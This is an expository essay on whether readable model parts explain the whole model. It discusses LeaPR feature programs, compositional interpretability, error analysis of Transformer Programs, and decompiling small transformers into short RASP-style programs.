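Additive models work best when each column of the data already means something. A single pixel or chessboard square means little on its own, so models for such data need richer features. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write these features. Each feature in their LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations) models is a Python function that takes an input and returns a number, with a one-line description in English. Decision trees then combine the features by comparing one at a time with a threshold and following the matching branch until they reach a prediction.

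The language model produces features in two ways. In the first, it is given some existing features, with scores for how useful each has been, and proposes ten more. In the second, a decision tree is built one question at a time. The method picks the branch responsible for the most error and prompts the language model for features that would separate the cases there. On handwritten digits, one branch contained mostly 5s and 8s, and the language model suggested a 30-line function that counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since a 5 has loose ends and an 8 has few.

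Both methods can produce up to 1,000 features. The final predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 trees with up to 50 levels each. Poesia and Sampaio don't give the number of nodes in these trees, but a single prediction can take as many as 25,000 comparisons. A chess model can also use up to 50,000 lines of code to compute its features. Poesia and Sampaio nevertheless write that features and predictions can be "readily inspected and understood".

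This is mostly fair for the features, as long as the reader looks at the code and not only at the description. One published example is supposed to measure the share of a text in the passive voice, but the code counts almost any form of "be" followed by another word, so it would count "was happy". Another should measure the share of first-person pronouns, but it converts the text to lower case before looking for a capital "I", so it never counts the most common first-person pronoun. Both descriptions would mislead a reader, but anyone who knows some Python can find the mistakes in a few minutes. Such mistakes would be much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

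The claim about predictions is less convincing, because the effect of one feature in a forest can depend on the others. A question deep in a tree applies only to inputs with certain answers to the questions above it, so the same feature can raise the prediction in one branch and lower it in another. To explain individual predictions, Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP values, a standard method for explaining black-box models. SHAP represents each prediction as a sum of feature contributions, which vary from input to input, but the forest does not compute its predictions by adding up such contributions.

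One LeaPR case study shows that the features are useful but that reading them isn't enough. The task was to tell land birds from water birds in images where the background usually matches the type of bird. A LeaPR model correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84 per cent of those on a water background. For one misclassified land bird, two of the three features with the largest SHAP values had descriptions that mentioned vegetation. The researchers could therefore see what had gone wrong, which they could not have done in the same way with an ordinary image classifier.

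But the model also had features that described the bird, such as the share of reddish pixels in the centre of the image, and the trained forest did not use them. Someone who had read only the list of features could easily have concluded that the model relied on the bird. They would have needed to know how the forest used the features to find out that it relied mainly on the background.

LeaPR models perform well enough for this to matter. The best one at detecting AI-written text had an F1 score of 98.8, compared with 99.0 for a specialised neural detector. In chess, a model trained on 200,000 positions chose a strong engine's top move 33.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a transformer trained on 50 million positions. But the same type of transformer reached 58.5 per cent with ten times as much data, while Poesia and Sampaio see negligible gains from training their forests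 on more than 200,000 positions. Their features also never use other features as inputs, and they suspect that harder tasks will require features that do.

### Compositional interpretability

Tull and colleagues come close to stating the argument as a definition. They call a model compositionally interpretable if every variable and every basic process in it has a human meaning. They represent the model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes stand for the processes that connect them, and an interpretation assigns meanings to the wires and boxes. The interpretation is "abstract" if it only names them, for example by calling a variable "brightness", and "concrete" if it also gives meanings to a variable's values, so that 0 means dark and 1 means bright. Ideally, the interpretation should be concrete too.

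One example predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. The season determines the average rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on. These two determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. A reader who knows what each box in the diagram means can explain why the ground is slippery in winter by following the boxes from bottom to top.

The definition sets no limit on size. Tull and colleagues say that in a "huge" rule-based model, "the interpretability is just as manifest and inherent as with a small model" as long as every variable and process has a concrete interpretation. At worst, a reader may need software to trace the model's decisions. Lipton would deny that such a model is transparent as a whole. The disagreement is partly about words, since Tull and colleagues agree that it matters whether a person can understand a model at a glance, but they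 call this simplicity rather than interpretability.

It isn't clear that Friedman and colleagues' programs meet the definition. Some of the news program's word categories have no clear meaning, so the interpretation is incomplete unless a reader accepts a list of words as a meaning. Tull and colleagues deliberately leave it to the researcher, user or person receiving the explanation to decide which terms are meaningful. That is reasonable, but two people can then apply the same definition to the same program and reach different conclusions.

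The definition also puts few constraints on how meanings combine. In the slippery-ground example, the reader already knows that rain makes things wet and that wet ground is slippery, so the meanings of the boxes fit together. The labels in a Transformer Program may not fit together in this way. A reader might correctly label one head "copies the category of the previous word" and another "looks for category 4 in the first head's output" without knowing what the pair is for. Tull and colleagues do mention a stricter type of interpretation, in which the human terms have their own rules for combining, which match how the model combines its processes. They don't require it, because most models in the field lack such well-organised terms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* makes a similar requirement central.

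Unlike a list of functions, a diagram of the connections between variables shows a reader which influences are impossible. If no path leads from one variable to another, changing the first cannot affect the second. This rules out little in a fully connected neural network, where every input can usually affect every output, but the gates of a Transformer Program let a reader rule out many influences in this way.

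### When the parts are enough

The models in this section differ in two ways that affect how far a reader can get by studying the parts.

| Model | Do features read other features? | How does the model combine the features? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | No | It adds up their contributions |
| LeaPR | No | It averages 500 decision trees |
| Transformer Program | Yes | It adds up their contributions |

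Philosophers of science have studied the more general problem of when a property of a system is nothing more than the sum of its parts. In a 1997 paper, William Wimsatt proposed four conditions for this, which he called aggregativity. The property should stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones. Adding or removing parts should change its amount but not its nature. The property should also stay the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together. Finally, the parts should not cooperate or interfere with one another. Mass meets all four conditions. Most interesting properties fail at least one, and Wimsatt thought scientists were too quick to treat them as aggregates.

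Understanding each feature is enough to understand the score in an additive model, because the order of the features makes no difference and removing one takes away exactly its own contribution. It is not enough to understand the model's final answer, which depends on which total is highest, so the same contribution may be decisive for one input and irrelevant for another. This is why the invented program's features were easy to read one by one, but it was harder to tell which names the program would label as locations.

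A forest fails the last condition even for its numerical output, because its features interact. Each feature is computed from the input alone, so a reader can still learn what it measures, but not how it affects the prediction in general.

The argument for additive models does not apply to Transformer Programs, even though they also end in a sum, because their functions are composed. In the toy program that recalls which number followed a letter, the first head copies the previous token and the second head uses that copy to find the right place. Without the copy, the second head has nothing to match against, so the program stops working if the first head is removed or the two are swapped. The two functions therefore cooperate, which breaks Wimsatt's last condition, and their order matters, which breaks his first.

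Composition also makes it misleading to explain an answer by listing each part's contribution. The classifier in such a program might give no weight to the first head's output. The list would then credit the answer entirely to the second head, even though that head could not have found it without the first. The arithmetic would be correct, but the explanation would omit the first head's half of the algorithm.

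A defender of the argument can reply that the second head's output is itself a function of the input, so the reader can describe the pair as the single feature "the number that followed this letter earlier, if there was one". Once every feature is described in terms of the input, the program is an ordinary additive model again. This reply works very well here, but less well when the combined function has no short description. The first premise is then much harder to satisfy, because the reader has to understand functions of functions.

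Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on how the functions group together. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. One of his examples is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Temperatures within a room soon even out, but heat moves slowly between rooms, and one can predict that movement by treating each room as having a single average temperature. Someone who studies each room on its own will be nearly right for a while. Over a longer period, they also need to know the average temperatures of the other rooms, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

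The same idea applies to a Transformer Program, although it has no short run and long run like this. A group of functions behaves like a room if the rest of the program depends on it only through a result that a reader can describe briefly. The reader could then replace the group with that description. The number of connections is a poor guide to whether this is possible. A head reads only three variables, but it can still interact strongly with the rest of the program because a single variable can carry decisive information, as the value 13 does when it marks a mismatched pair of brackets.

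The two heads in the toy program form such a group only because nothing later uses the value from the first head's exception at position 9. In a program with three layers and many more heads, another function might well use such a value, and a reader who relied on the description "copies the previous token" would then predict the wrong output.

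## When do readable parts fail to explain the whole?

If understanding a program's functions were enough to understand the program, reading them should be enough to explain its mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried this with Transformer Programs by searching for inputs that the programs get wrong and then reading the code to find out why.

Lee and colleagues trained models on nine tasks, with 48 model sizes per task and five random starting points per size, for a total of 2,160 training runs. Seven of the tasks came from Friedman and colleagues. The other two were versions of addition introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, in which Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues reproduced the original study.

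Friedman and colleagues scored their programs by token accuracy, which counts each position of an answer separately. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, the share of inputs for which every position is right. A sorting program fails if even one digit of its output is wrong, so sequence accuracy better measures whether a program does its task. The table gives both measures for the best program on each task.

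| Task | Complete answers right (%) | Single positions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.73 | 75.12 |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45 | 82.89 |
| Addition with hints | 39.66 | 91.52 |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75 | 99.35 |
| Double histogram | 97.45 | 98.41 |
| Dyck-1 | 98.60 | 99.89 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |

In the task Friedman and colleagues called Most-Freq, a program ranks symbols by frequency, with ties ordered by first appearance. The best program got 83 per cent of positions right but fewer than 17 per cent of complete answers. Errors accumulate over a sequence, so a program with an independent 83 per cent chance of being right at each of seven positions would get all seven right only 27 per cent of the time. The 83 per cent score may also be inflated, because it includes the unused positions after the end of the ranking.

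A perfect score on sampled inputs doesn't rule out errors on other inputs. For selected programs, Lee and colleagues therefore used a tool that translates the program's operations and weights into logical constraints, and Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying them. They fixed the input length and checked whether any permitted input leads to an answer that breaks the rules of the task. When Z3 returned such an input, they ran the Python program on it and accepted it as a counterexample only if the program's answer was wrong.

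Both programs with perfect scores in the table make mistakes. The histogram program fails on seven 4s, and the sorting program turns 3 3 3 3 3 3 into 1 3 3 3 3 3.

The solver can prove that there are no errors at a given input length, if the constraints describe the program correctly, but it soon becomes slow as inputs get longer. For one double histogram program, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs of six symbols and had not finished checking inputs of seven symbols after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 seven-symbol inputs and found no errors.

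### A correct count and a wrong answer

In the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the 4 appears four times, the 3 twice and the 1 once, so the correct ranking is 4 3 1. The baseline program for frequency ranking outputs 4 4 1. To find out why it puts a second 4 where the 3 belongs, Lee and colleagues looked at a first-layer attention head that counts the 4s in the input. The head writes the correct count, four, at the first two positions of the answer.

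These are the class scores at the second position, with the count's weighted contribution shown separately:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count's contribution, the right answer leads by less than 0.1 points. The count lowers 3's score by more than 8 points but 4's by less than 2, so 4 ends up about 7 points ahead.

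No single step looks like a mistake. The head counts correctly, and the weights make some sense, because a 4 that appears often probably belongs near the start of the ranking. At the first position, the count and weights correctly help 4 score higher than 3. But the head writes the same number at the second position, where 4 is no longer the right answer. Other features have to offset this, and on this input they don't. The program also doesn't directly prevent repeated symbols, because it chooses each position's answer from that position's own total.

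"Counts the 4s" is a complete and accurate description of what the head computes at these positions. But a reader can't tell whether the count will help or hurt on a given input without also knowing the weights and the total of all the other contributions, which changes from input to input.

If another feature favoured 4 over 3 by more than 7.043 points, setting that feature apart would also put 3 back ahead of 4, so it is too simple to say that the count caused the error. Lee and colleagues also point out that leaving a term out of the sum is not the same as removing the head from the program. Later functions may read the count, and their contributions would still be in the first row of the table.

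The full list of scores complicates the explanation further, because answer 1 comes second with a total of 10.887 and the right answer comes third. Lowering only the score for 4 would have made the program answer 4 1 1, which is also wrong.

A later program gives that answer. Lee and colleagues trained it with more data, a slightly larger model, and many more inputs in which several symbols tie for first place. They report a sequence accuracy of 57.60 per cent, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16.45 per cent because they measured it on a test set with more ties and before making the network's choices discrete.

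In the new program, the corresponding head counts the 3s when the symbol at its position is a 3, and it correctly counts two. The other contributions total 17.165 for answer 3 and 11.629 for answer 1, but each counted 3 subtracts about 4 points from answer 3 and adds about 1 to answer 1. Answer 1 therefore wins by 13.771 to 9.036. Answer 4 is less than 0.005 points behind answer 1, so the new program narrowly avoids the old mistake.

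The negative weight makes finding more 3s count against answering 3, which seems perverse. It may correct for other features that count the same 3s too heavily, as the negative weight on the doctor's record of a fever did in the earlier example. But nobody could confirm this by reading this head alone.

Each of the two programs has four layers, each with 16 attention heads and 8 feed-forward components, for a total of 96 components. The older program has 2,145 lines of code and the newer one 2,022, not counting the classifier's weights. Lee and colleagues traced a few functions on particular inputs and could explain why those answers were wrong, but they did not recover either program's ranking algorithm. They say reading each component separately is not enough because a count may feed both the classifier and later functions, lookup tables combine several intermediate values, and different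 inputs follow different branches.

This shows that people can explain individual errors correctly without understanding the program well enough to predict the next one. Someone might still recover the algorithm with more effort.

### Purposes spread over a program

Programmers have similar trouble with human-written code. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) argued that understanding a program means recovering the intentions behind it. They called a technique for carrying out an intention a plan, and called a plan delocalized if its lines are scattered across the program.

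They filmed six professional programmers talking aloud while adding a feature to a Fortran program that managed a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers. The program had about 300 lines in 15 routines, and some of the programmers thought its documentation was better than average. The task was to add a command that restores a record the user had deleted earlier in the same session. Three of the six finished within the allotted 90 minutes.

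To write a command for restoring records, one programmer used the routine for deleting records as a template. It contained a line that adds 1 to a variable called `NCHNGE`, which the documentation described as the number of changes to the database in the current session. He asked himself, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so", and copied the line. But the program uses this count only at the end of the session, to decide whether to save the database. Restoring a record undoes a change, so the new command should have subtracted 1. He could have learned this from a line in the main routine, but he wasn't looking there.

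Another line in the deletion routine sets a variable called `IREC` to zero. According to the documentation, `IREC` holds the number of the current record, or zero if there is none. An experienced programmer concluded that the line marks the deleted record as nonexistent. The line actually stops a search routine elsewhere from reusing the deleted record's number in the next command. Another programmer discovered this because the line confused him so much that he followed the variable through the program.

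The two misunderstandings led to unnecessary saving and searching, but not to wrong results. Letovsky and Soloway also found two pieces of redundant code that the programmers failed to notice. Each piece looked reasonable by itself, and a reader would have had to compare it with distant code to see that it did nothing useful.

Letovsky and Soloway explained the first mistake by distinguishing a variable's role from its goal. The role of `NCHNGE` is to hold the number of changes, and its goal is to help decide whether to save the database. The documentation gave only the role, as does a label such as "counts the 4s". To learn how the count affects the ranking, a reader has to look at the classifier's weights and at every later function that uses the count.

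Transformer Programs are easier to investigate in one respect. Their gates already show where the program uses each value, which Letovsky and Soloway suggested building tools to do. But the classifier reads nearly every value, so the effect of almost any function depends on numbers outside its own code.

The comparison is also limited because a person wrote the Fortran program, so each line had a purpose that a reader could in principle discover. No one designed the program that gradient descent produces, so a count in it may be useful in several unrelated ways that no single plan explains.

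Letovsky and Soloway warn that the six programmers they studied may not be typical. They had no second group working on a version with the related lines placed together, so the study illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Still, experienced programmers misread a program that was documented, had meaningful variable names, and was 300 lines long, about a seventh of the length of the ranking programs.

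### The missing label

On the histogram task, reading the code worked much better. For an input of seven 4s, the correct output is 7 at every position, but the solver found that the program outputs 6 at every position. Lee and colleagues then read the code and saw that the relevant head correctly counts seven 4s. The error came from the classifier weights file, whose first line lists only 1 through 6 as possible answers. The method takes this list from the training data, and no training example had required a 7.

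This line explains more than one wrong answer. Whatever the other functions compute, the program can only give answers that are on the list. With six symbols and at most seven positions, there are 335,922 possible inputs, and six of them consist of one symbol repeated seven times. A reader who has seen the list knows that the program fails on all six. It is usually hard to learn a general fact about a whole program from one part, but it is easy here because no other part can make a difference. In the ranking program, by contrast, other contributions to a score may outweigh any single one.

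Lee and colleagues added training inputs in which one symbol appears many times, including some that require a 7, and retrained the entire model from five starting points instead of editing the program. They checked the discrete form of all five networks on all 335,922 inputs and found no errors.

This is the best evidence in their work for the value of readable parts. Reading the code exposed the cause of a failure that a test set had missed, and led to a remedy that worked every time. But the missing label could not explain every error. Lee and colleagues took another model of the same size, trained in the original way, and ran it on every input. It gave 42 wrong answers. Only 6 of these inputs required a 7. In the other 36, some symbol appeared six times, and 6 was already on the list. The new training data removed these errors too.

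The repaired programs are not necessarily easy to follow. Lee and colleagues worked out the scores of one of them at the first position of the same input, seven 4s:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| The count of 4s, which is 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of these counts, which is 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

In this program, a count of seven lowers the score for answer 7 and raises the score for 6, although one would expect it to raise the score for 7. Another head adds up the counts at all seven positions, and the result, 49, puts 7 ahead. The program answers every possible input correctly, but Lee and colleagues established this by running it on all of them. Even for a task as simple as counting, "finds the count and outputs it" would be a poor description of how the program chooses its answer.

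Changing the training data was much less successful for sorting. Five networks that Lee and colleagues trained in the original way made between 4 and 20 errors each on the 19,530 possible inputs. When they added training inputs with many repeated digits, all five networks correctly handled six copies of the same digit, but the average number of errors rose from 11 to 48. After about 30 training runs with various mixtures of examples, they got one network with no errors, but the mixture that produced it gave 68 errors from another starting point. Knowing which inputs a program gets wrong, or even why, may therefore not be enough to train a better one.

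These results come from a preprint about one architecture and very small tasks. For most tasks, Lee and colleagues present the best of many programs, and they trace the ranking programs on only one input, so it's unclear how often a correct count leads to a wrong answer. They disclose that they used generative AI tools to help with the implementation, analysis and writing, and say that they reviewed the results themselves. The failing inputs are the firmest evidence because running a program is enough to confirm them, whereas explaining the failures requires more judgement.

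### Simple parts and many parts

Friedman and colleagues could have made each function more powerful, so that a program might need fewer of them. If a variable has eight values, a predicate row that could mark any set of keys would have 2^8, or 256, possible settings instead of eight. They found in a preliminary experiment that such rows made the programs harder to understand, and they don't report that the programs became shorter.

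They also considered letting a head rank all the keys and read from the highest-ranked match. One head could then find the most recent opening bracket at the same level of nesting, which is useful for checking whether brackets balance. But its code would need an ordering of all the keys for each query value, and eight keys have 40,320 possible orderings. The head's behavior would also be harder to interpret. Without a ranking, if a head reads from a matching position, we know that it is the closest match. With a ranking, we would also have to know how every other key scored.

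A different drawback of simple functions is that a program may need more layers to do the same task. Because a restricted predicate can't easily express "less than", the sorting program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand has three layers, one more than the short RASP program, and each layer has one counting head for every digit in the alphabet. The program counts each digit separately, adds up the counts and then looks up the answer.

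Lee and colleagues' program for addition gets deeper as the numbers get longer. In 348 + 652, the last column adds up to 10, which produces a carry. The other two columns each add up to 9, so they pass on any carry they receive. The first digit of the answer, 1000, therefore depends on the last digits of both inputs. The program uses one layer per digit to pass carries and two more for the rest of the work, so it needs *n* + 2 layers to add *n*-digit numbers. Each step is easy to understand, but 20-digit numbers would need 22 layers. They don't claim that this is the smallest possible program.

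For frequency ranking, they managed with two layers, but only by using a very large lookup table. The heads find how often each symbol occurs and where it first appears. The table takes these values, together with the position in the ranking, and returns the symbol that belongs there. Its size grows roughly as

$$N^V$$

where *N* is the length of the sequence and *V* is the number of symbols. For seven positions and six symbols, this is 7^6, or 117,649. Doubling the length to 14 gives about 7.5 million.

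Every row of such a table is as easy to read as code can be. A table of all 335,922 inputs and their answers could even replace the whole program. Each row would be clear, but the table would not explain how to rank symbols. Splitting a program into small enough pieces can therefore always produce readable parts, as long as the number of pieces is unlimited.

The hand-written ranking program is still easy to understand because its table follows a simple rule, which is to put the highest count first and break ties by first appearance. Someone who knows the rule can ignore the individual rows. The reader of a trained program starts without such a rule and may not find one in the code.

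Simple functions may also be harder to train. In one addition run, the network got every digit right in 90.50 per cent of its answers while its heads could still blend several variables. After Lee and colleagues converted it into a program, that figure fell to 14.16 per cent. Even the best addition program from their later experiments computes 19 + 22 as 31, an error that looks like a lost carry.

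One can search for a smaller program that does the same thing as a large one, and read that instead. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs in C-RASP, a counting-based variant of RASP. The method makes small random changes to a program, favours shorter versions, and uses an automatic checker to prove that the result accepts the same strings as the original. It succeeded within five minutes on 15 of 18 small tasks with yes-or-no answers. However, the method needs a C-RASP program to start from, and Jiang and colleagues know of no way to train a transformer so that such a program can be extracted from it.

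## Is there a simpler program underneath?

A reader who can't follow a 2,000-line program doesn't know whether the network's mechanism is that complicated or the program is a bad description of a simple mechanism. A table of a million products, for example, is a bad description of multiplication.

To show that the network's mechanism is simple, someone has to find a short program among the network's own steps, switch off everything the program leaves out, and check that the answers stay the same. Finding a shorter program with the same outputs isn't enough because, as the five-line program for reversing strings showed, a short program can give the right answers even if the network works differently.

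Huang and colleagues ran this test on small transformers they had trained without the restrictions of a Transformer Program. Earlier work had suggested that transformers trained on short inputs keep working on longer ones when the task has a short RASP program. If so, transformers that generalize this way might contain such programs, and it should be possible to extract them.

### An exact translation

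The first step rewrites the whole network in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a variant of RASP in which attention can spread over many positions, as in a real transformer. A D-RASP program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which have one entry for each possible token or position. `select` and `aggregate` work much as in RASP, except that `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of true or false. `element_wise_op` corresponds to a feed-forward layer, and `project` turns a variable into class scores.

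An ordinary transformer adds its token and position information together into one vector, which is partly why the vector is hard to read. The translation separates them again. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be the values of `token` and `pos` at position *i*, let *E* and *P* be the matrices that turn them into the network's vectors, and let *M* combine a head's query and key weights. The head's score for a pair of positions *i* and *s* is then

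$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^{T}M(Et_s+Pp_s)=t_i^{T}(E^{T}ME)t_s+t_i^{T}(E^{T}MP)p_s+p_i^{T}(P^{T}ME)t_s+p_i^{T}(P^{T}MP)p_s$$

Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line. The matrix $E^{T}ME$ has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly a "b" at one position attends to an "a" at another.

This only works if the network treats a sum as the sum of its parts, and one component does not. Before each head and feed-forward layer, layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. It turns both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1), so what happens to one part of the vector depends on the size of the rest. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can take the place of this changing divisor:

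$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta\;\Rightarrow\;(x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The learned numbers γ and β rescale and shift the result, and γ′ is the constant replacement. Huang and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the network computes.

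The price is length. The translation needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. With four heads per layer, a variable can skip the heads or pass through any one of them, which gives five versions of it. Each version can then also pass through the feed-forward layer, which makes ten. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of `select` lines grows about a hundredfold, because every head compares every variable with every other. Huang and colleagues' counting procedure gives these figures for a network with four layers of four heads:

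| Layer | Variables going in | Lines that the layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |

The program has 16,201,616 lines, including the final ones that compute the answer. Many of its variables still have one entry per token or position, so a reader could look up what their entries stand for. The outputs of feed-forward layers are an exception at this stage. The network's task was only to name the most frequent symbol in a string, but no one would discover that by reading sixteen million lines, however clear each one was.

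### Cutting the program down

The second step tests which lines matter. It gives each connection in the network a gate, and when a gate closes, the receiving component gets a constant instead of the usual signal. A constant carries no information about the input, so if the answers stay the same, the network didn't need that connection to produce them. Training chooses the gates by minimizing

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}\big)+\lambda R$$

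The first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's, and *R* is the expected number of open gates. A larger λ gives a shorter program that agrees less well with the original network. Huang and colleagues tried many values of λ for each network and kept the shortest program that passed their test of agreement.

They avoid writing out all sixteen million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and layers, where each connection stands for many lines. They then divide the remaining connections into finer pieces and prune again.

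The remaining lines still contain learned matrices and small neural networks. Where possible, the method replaces these with named operations from a library. For example, `k==q` selects positions that hold the same value as the query, and `k==q-1` selects the position just before it. For feed-forward layers, one operation puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 everywhere else. The method keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the network.

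Most operations don't match a named one. In the published programs, named operations replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations. The method pushes the numbers in the remaining matrices towards zero or whole numbers to make patterns easier to see. A person then has to interpret these matrices, along with samples of what the remaining feed-forward operations do.

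A program passes if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position scored during training, so this is much stricter than requiring agreement on 90 per cent of individual positions. Successful programs matched the network on an average of 95 per cent of inputs.

These programs therefore lack an advantage of Transformer Programs, whose Python version leaves nothing out. The exact D-RASP program is unreadable, and the short, readable one may disagree with the network on one input in ten. Huang and colleagues call a program that passes the test causally faithful. That description seems a little generous, because some of the agreement may come from training the constants and some of the replacement parts to imitate the network. A pruned connection may also have been doing the same job as one that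 stayed. The test does show that a small part of the network, with some adjustment, can produce nearly all of its answers.

### Four lines for nested brackets

One of the networks learned a language of nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, and at most four brackets open at once. At each position, it has to say which symbols may come next, including an end marker if the string could stop there. The whole recovered program is:

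```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no `select`, so it spreads attention evenly over everything up to the current position. `a1` then holds the separate shares of "a", "b" and the start marker among the symbols so far. The second line turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth turns each into a yes or a no.

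The second line allows "b" if there are more a's than b's, and the end marker if the numbers are equal. It should allow another "a" only if fewer than four brackets are open, which is hard to tell from shares alone. But every string has exactly one start marker, so the start marker's share is the share of a single symbol. The line allows an "a" if the share of a's exceeds the share of b's by less than four times that amount.

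| String so far | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Share of start marker | Brackets open | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a b | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a or b |
| a a a a | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4 | b |
| a a b b | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 | a or end |

A reader who understands this can see why the method works for strings of any length, at least until the shares become too small to tell apart. It explains the whole program, and the Transformer Programs for sorting and ranking came with no such explanation.

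The four lines make the program look shorter than it is. The second line is still a learned function, and its code doesn't contain the rule about four open brackets. Huang and colleagues inferred that rule from the function's outputs on sample inputs, eleven of which they show. This is a small problem here, because the function takes only three shares that add up to one, and a person could check it on a fine grid of values. With hundreds of inputs, a single line of this kind could hide as much as a whole network.

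### Which networks have short programs?

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They counted a network as generalizing if it got at least 90 per cent of the longest inputs completely right. For each task, they tried many sizes and settings and kept the network that generalized best:

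| Best network for each task | Number of tasks | Short program found |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalizes to longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, does not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, generalizes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, does not generalize | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues translated two networks that name the most frequent symbol, the network with the 16,201,616-line program and a one-layer network whose exact program has 56 lines. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which calculate each symbol's share, use the shares as class scores and pick the highest. The larger network had a far longer program, but the mechanism that produced its answers was no more complicated.

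They found something similar when they trained ten copies of a one-layer network on this task from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten copies gave the same program. The patterns differed only in where the network did the computation, such as which head it used, and the program doesn't specify those details.

Some of the recovered programs also differ substantially for the same task. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, one network yielded a program that stores triples of symbols, while another yielded one that uses only attention. This suggests that the programs reflect the networks they came from, because a method that merely found a convenient program for each task would probably have produced the same one twice.

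To sort a list of different numbers, the program attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, then 9, then 10, then 15. This is a general rule, unlike the partial rules that Friedman and colleagues found in their Sort program. But the tasks aren't quite the same. This network writes one number at a time and takes its earlier output as input, while a Transformer Program has to fill every position at once and handle repeated digits.

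Huang, Bakalova and colleagues conclude in *Decompiling Transformers* that networks which generalize tend to be more interpretable than others of similar size. The pattern is strong but has exceptions. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they trained ten networks from different starting points. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 yielded short programs, but the two groups only partly overlapped. On one task, all ten networks generalized but only seven yielded programs. On another, none generalized but two yielded programs. A short program can evidently be wrong about longer inputs, so finding one doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the rule.

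### What a failed search means

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that doesn't generalize probably relies on heuristics that have no short program, so they don't regard the failures to find one as a weakness of their method. They state in their conference slides that the method applies only to networks that actually implement RASP algorithms. They may well be right, but if a failed search always counts as evidence that the network is complicated, no result could show that the search missed a short program.

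The five languages on which a network generalized and the search still failed are therefore the most informative cases. One is the language of nested brackets with at most three open at once. The program for a limit of four would work here with the 4 changed to a 3, and the search also succeeded for limits of two and twelve. The network for a limit of three has one layer with one head and answered every test input correctly. The search failed because replacing the divisor in layer normalization with a constant changed the network's behavior. Perhaps the network uses that division to compute its answer. If so, its mechanism could still be short, but only in a programming language that includes that step.

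Another of the five consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. To check a string, you only need to see whether the last symbol that isn't a 2 is a 0. But theoretical work had already predicted that C-RASP, the counting-based variant, can't express this rule. So a rule can be simple to state in English and still have no program in a particular programming language.

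Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program because of layer normalization or because a feed-forward layer is hard to break into simpler parts. They consider this uncommon, but among the formal languages the search failed for 5 of the 14 networks that generalized. That is a high failure rate if those networks have simple mechanisms.

The failures on networks that don't generalize are more convincing, because Huang and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first is that layer normalization was again the cause. When they left it unchanged and only pruned connections, most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections to give the same answers.

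The second is that the search was trying to reproduce erratic answers on long inputs. Huang and colleagues picked six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on the longest ones, and required agreement only on the shorter inputs. Three then passed the first stage of pruning, which decides whether a network can be decompiled. The other three still failed almost completely once a constant replaced the divisor. Those three may be complicated even on inputs they answer correctly, although layer normalization could again be part of the reason they failed.

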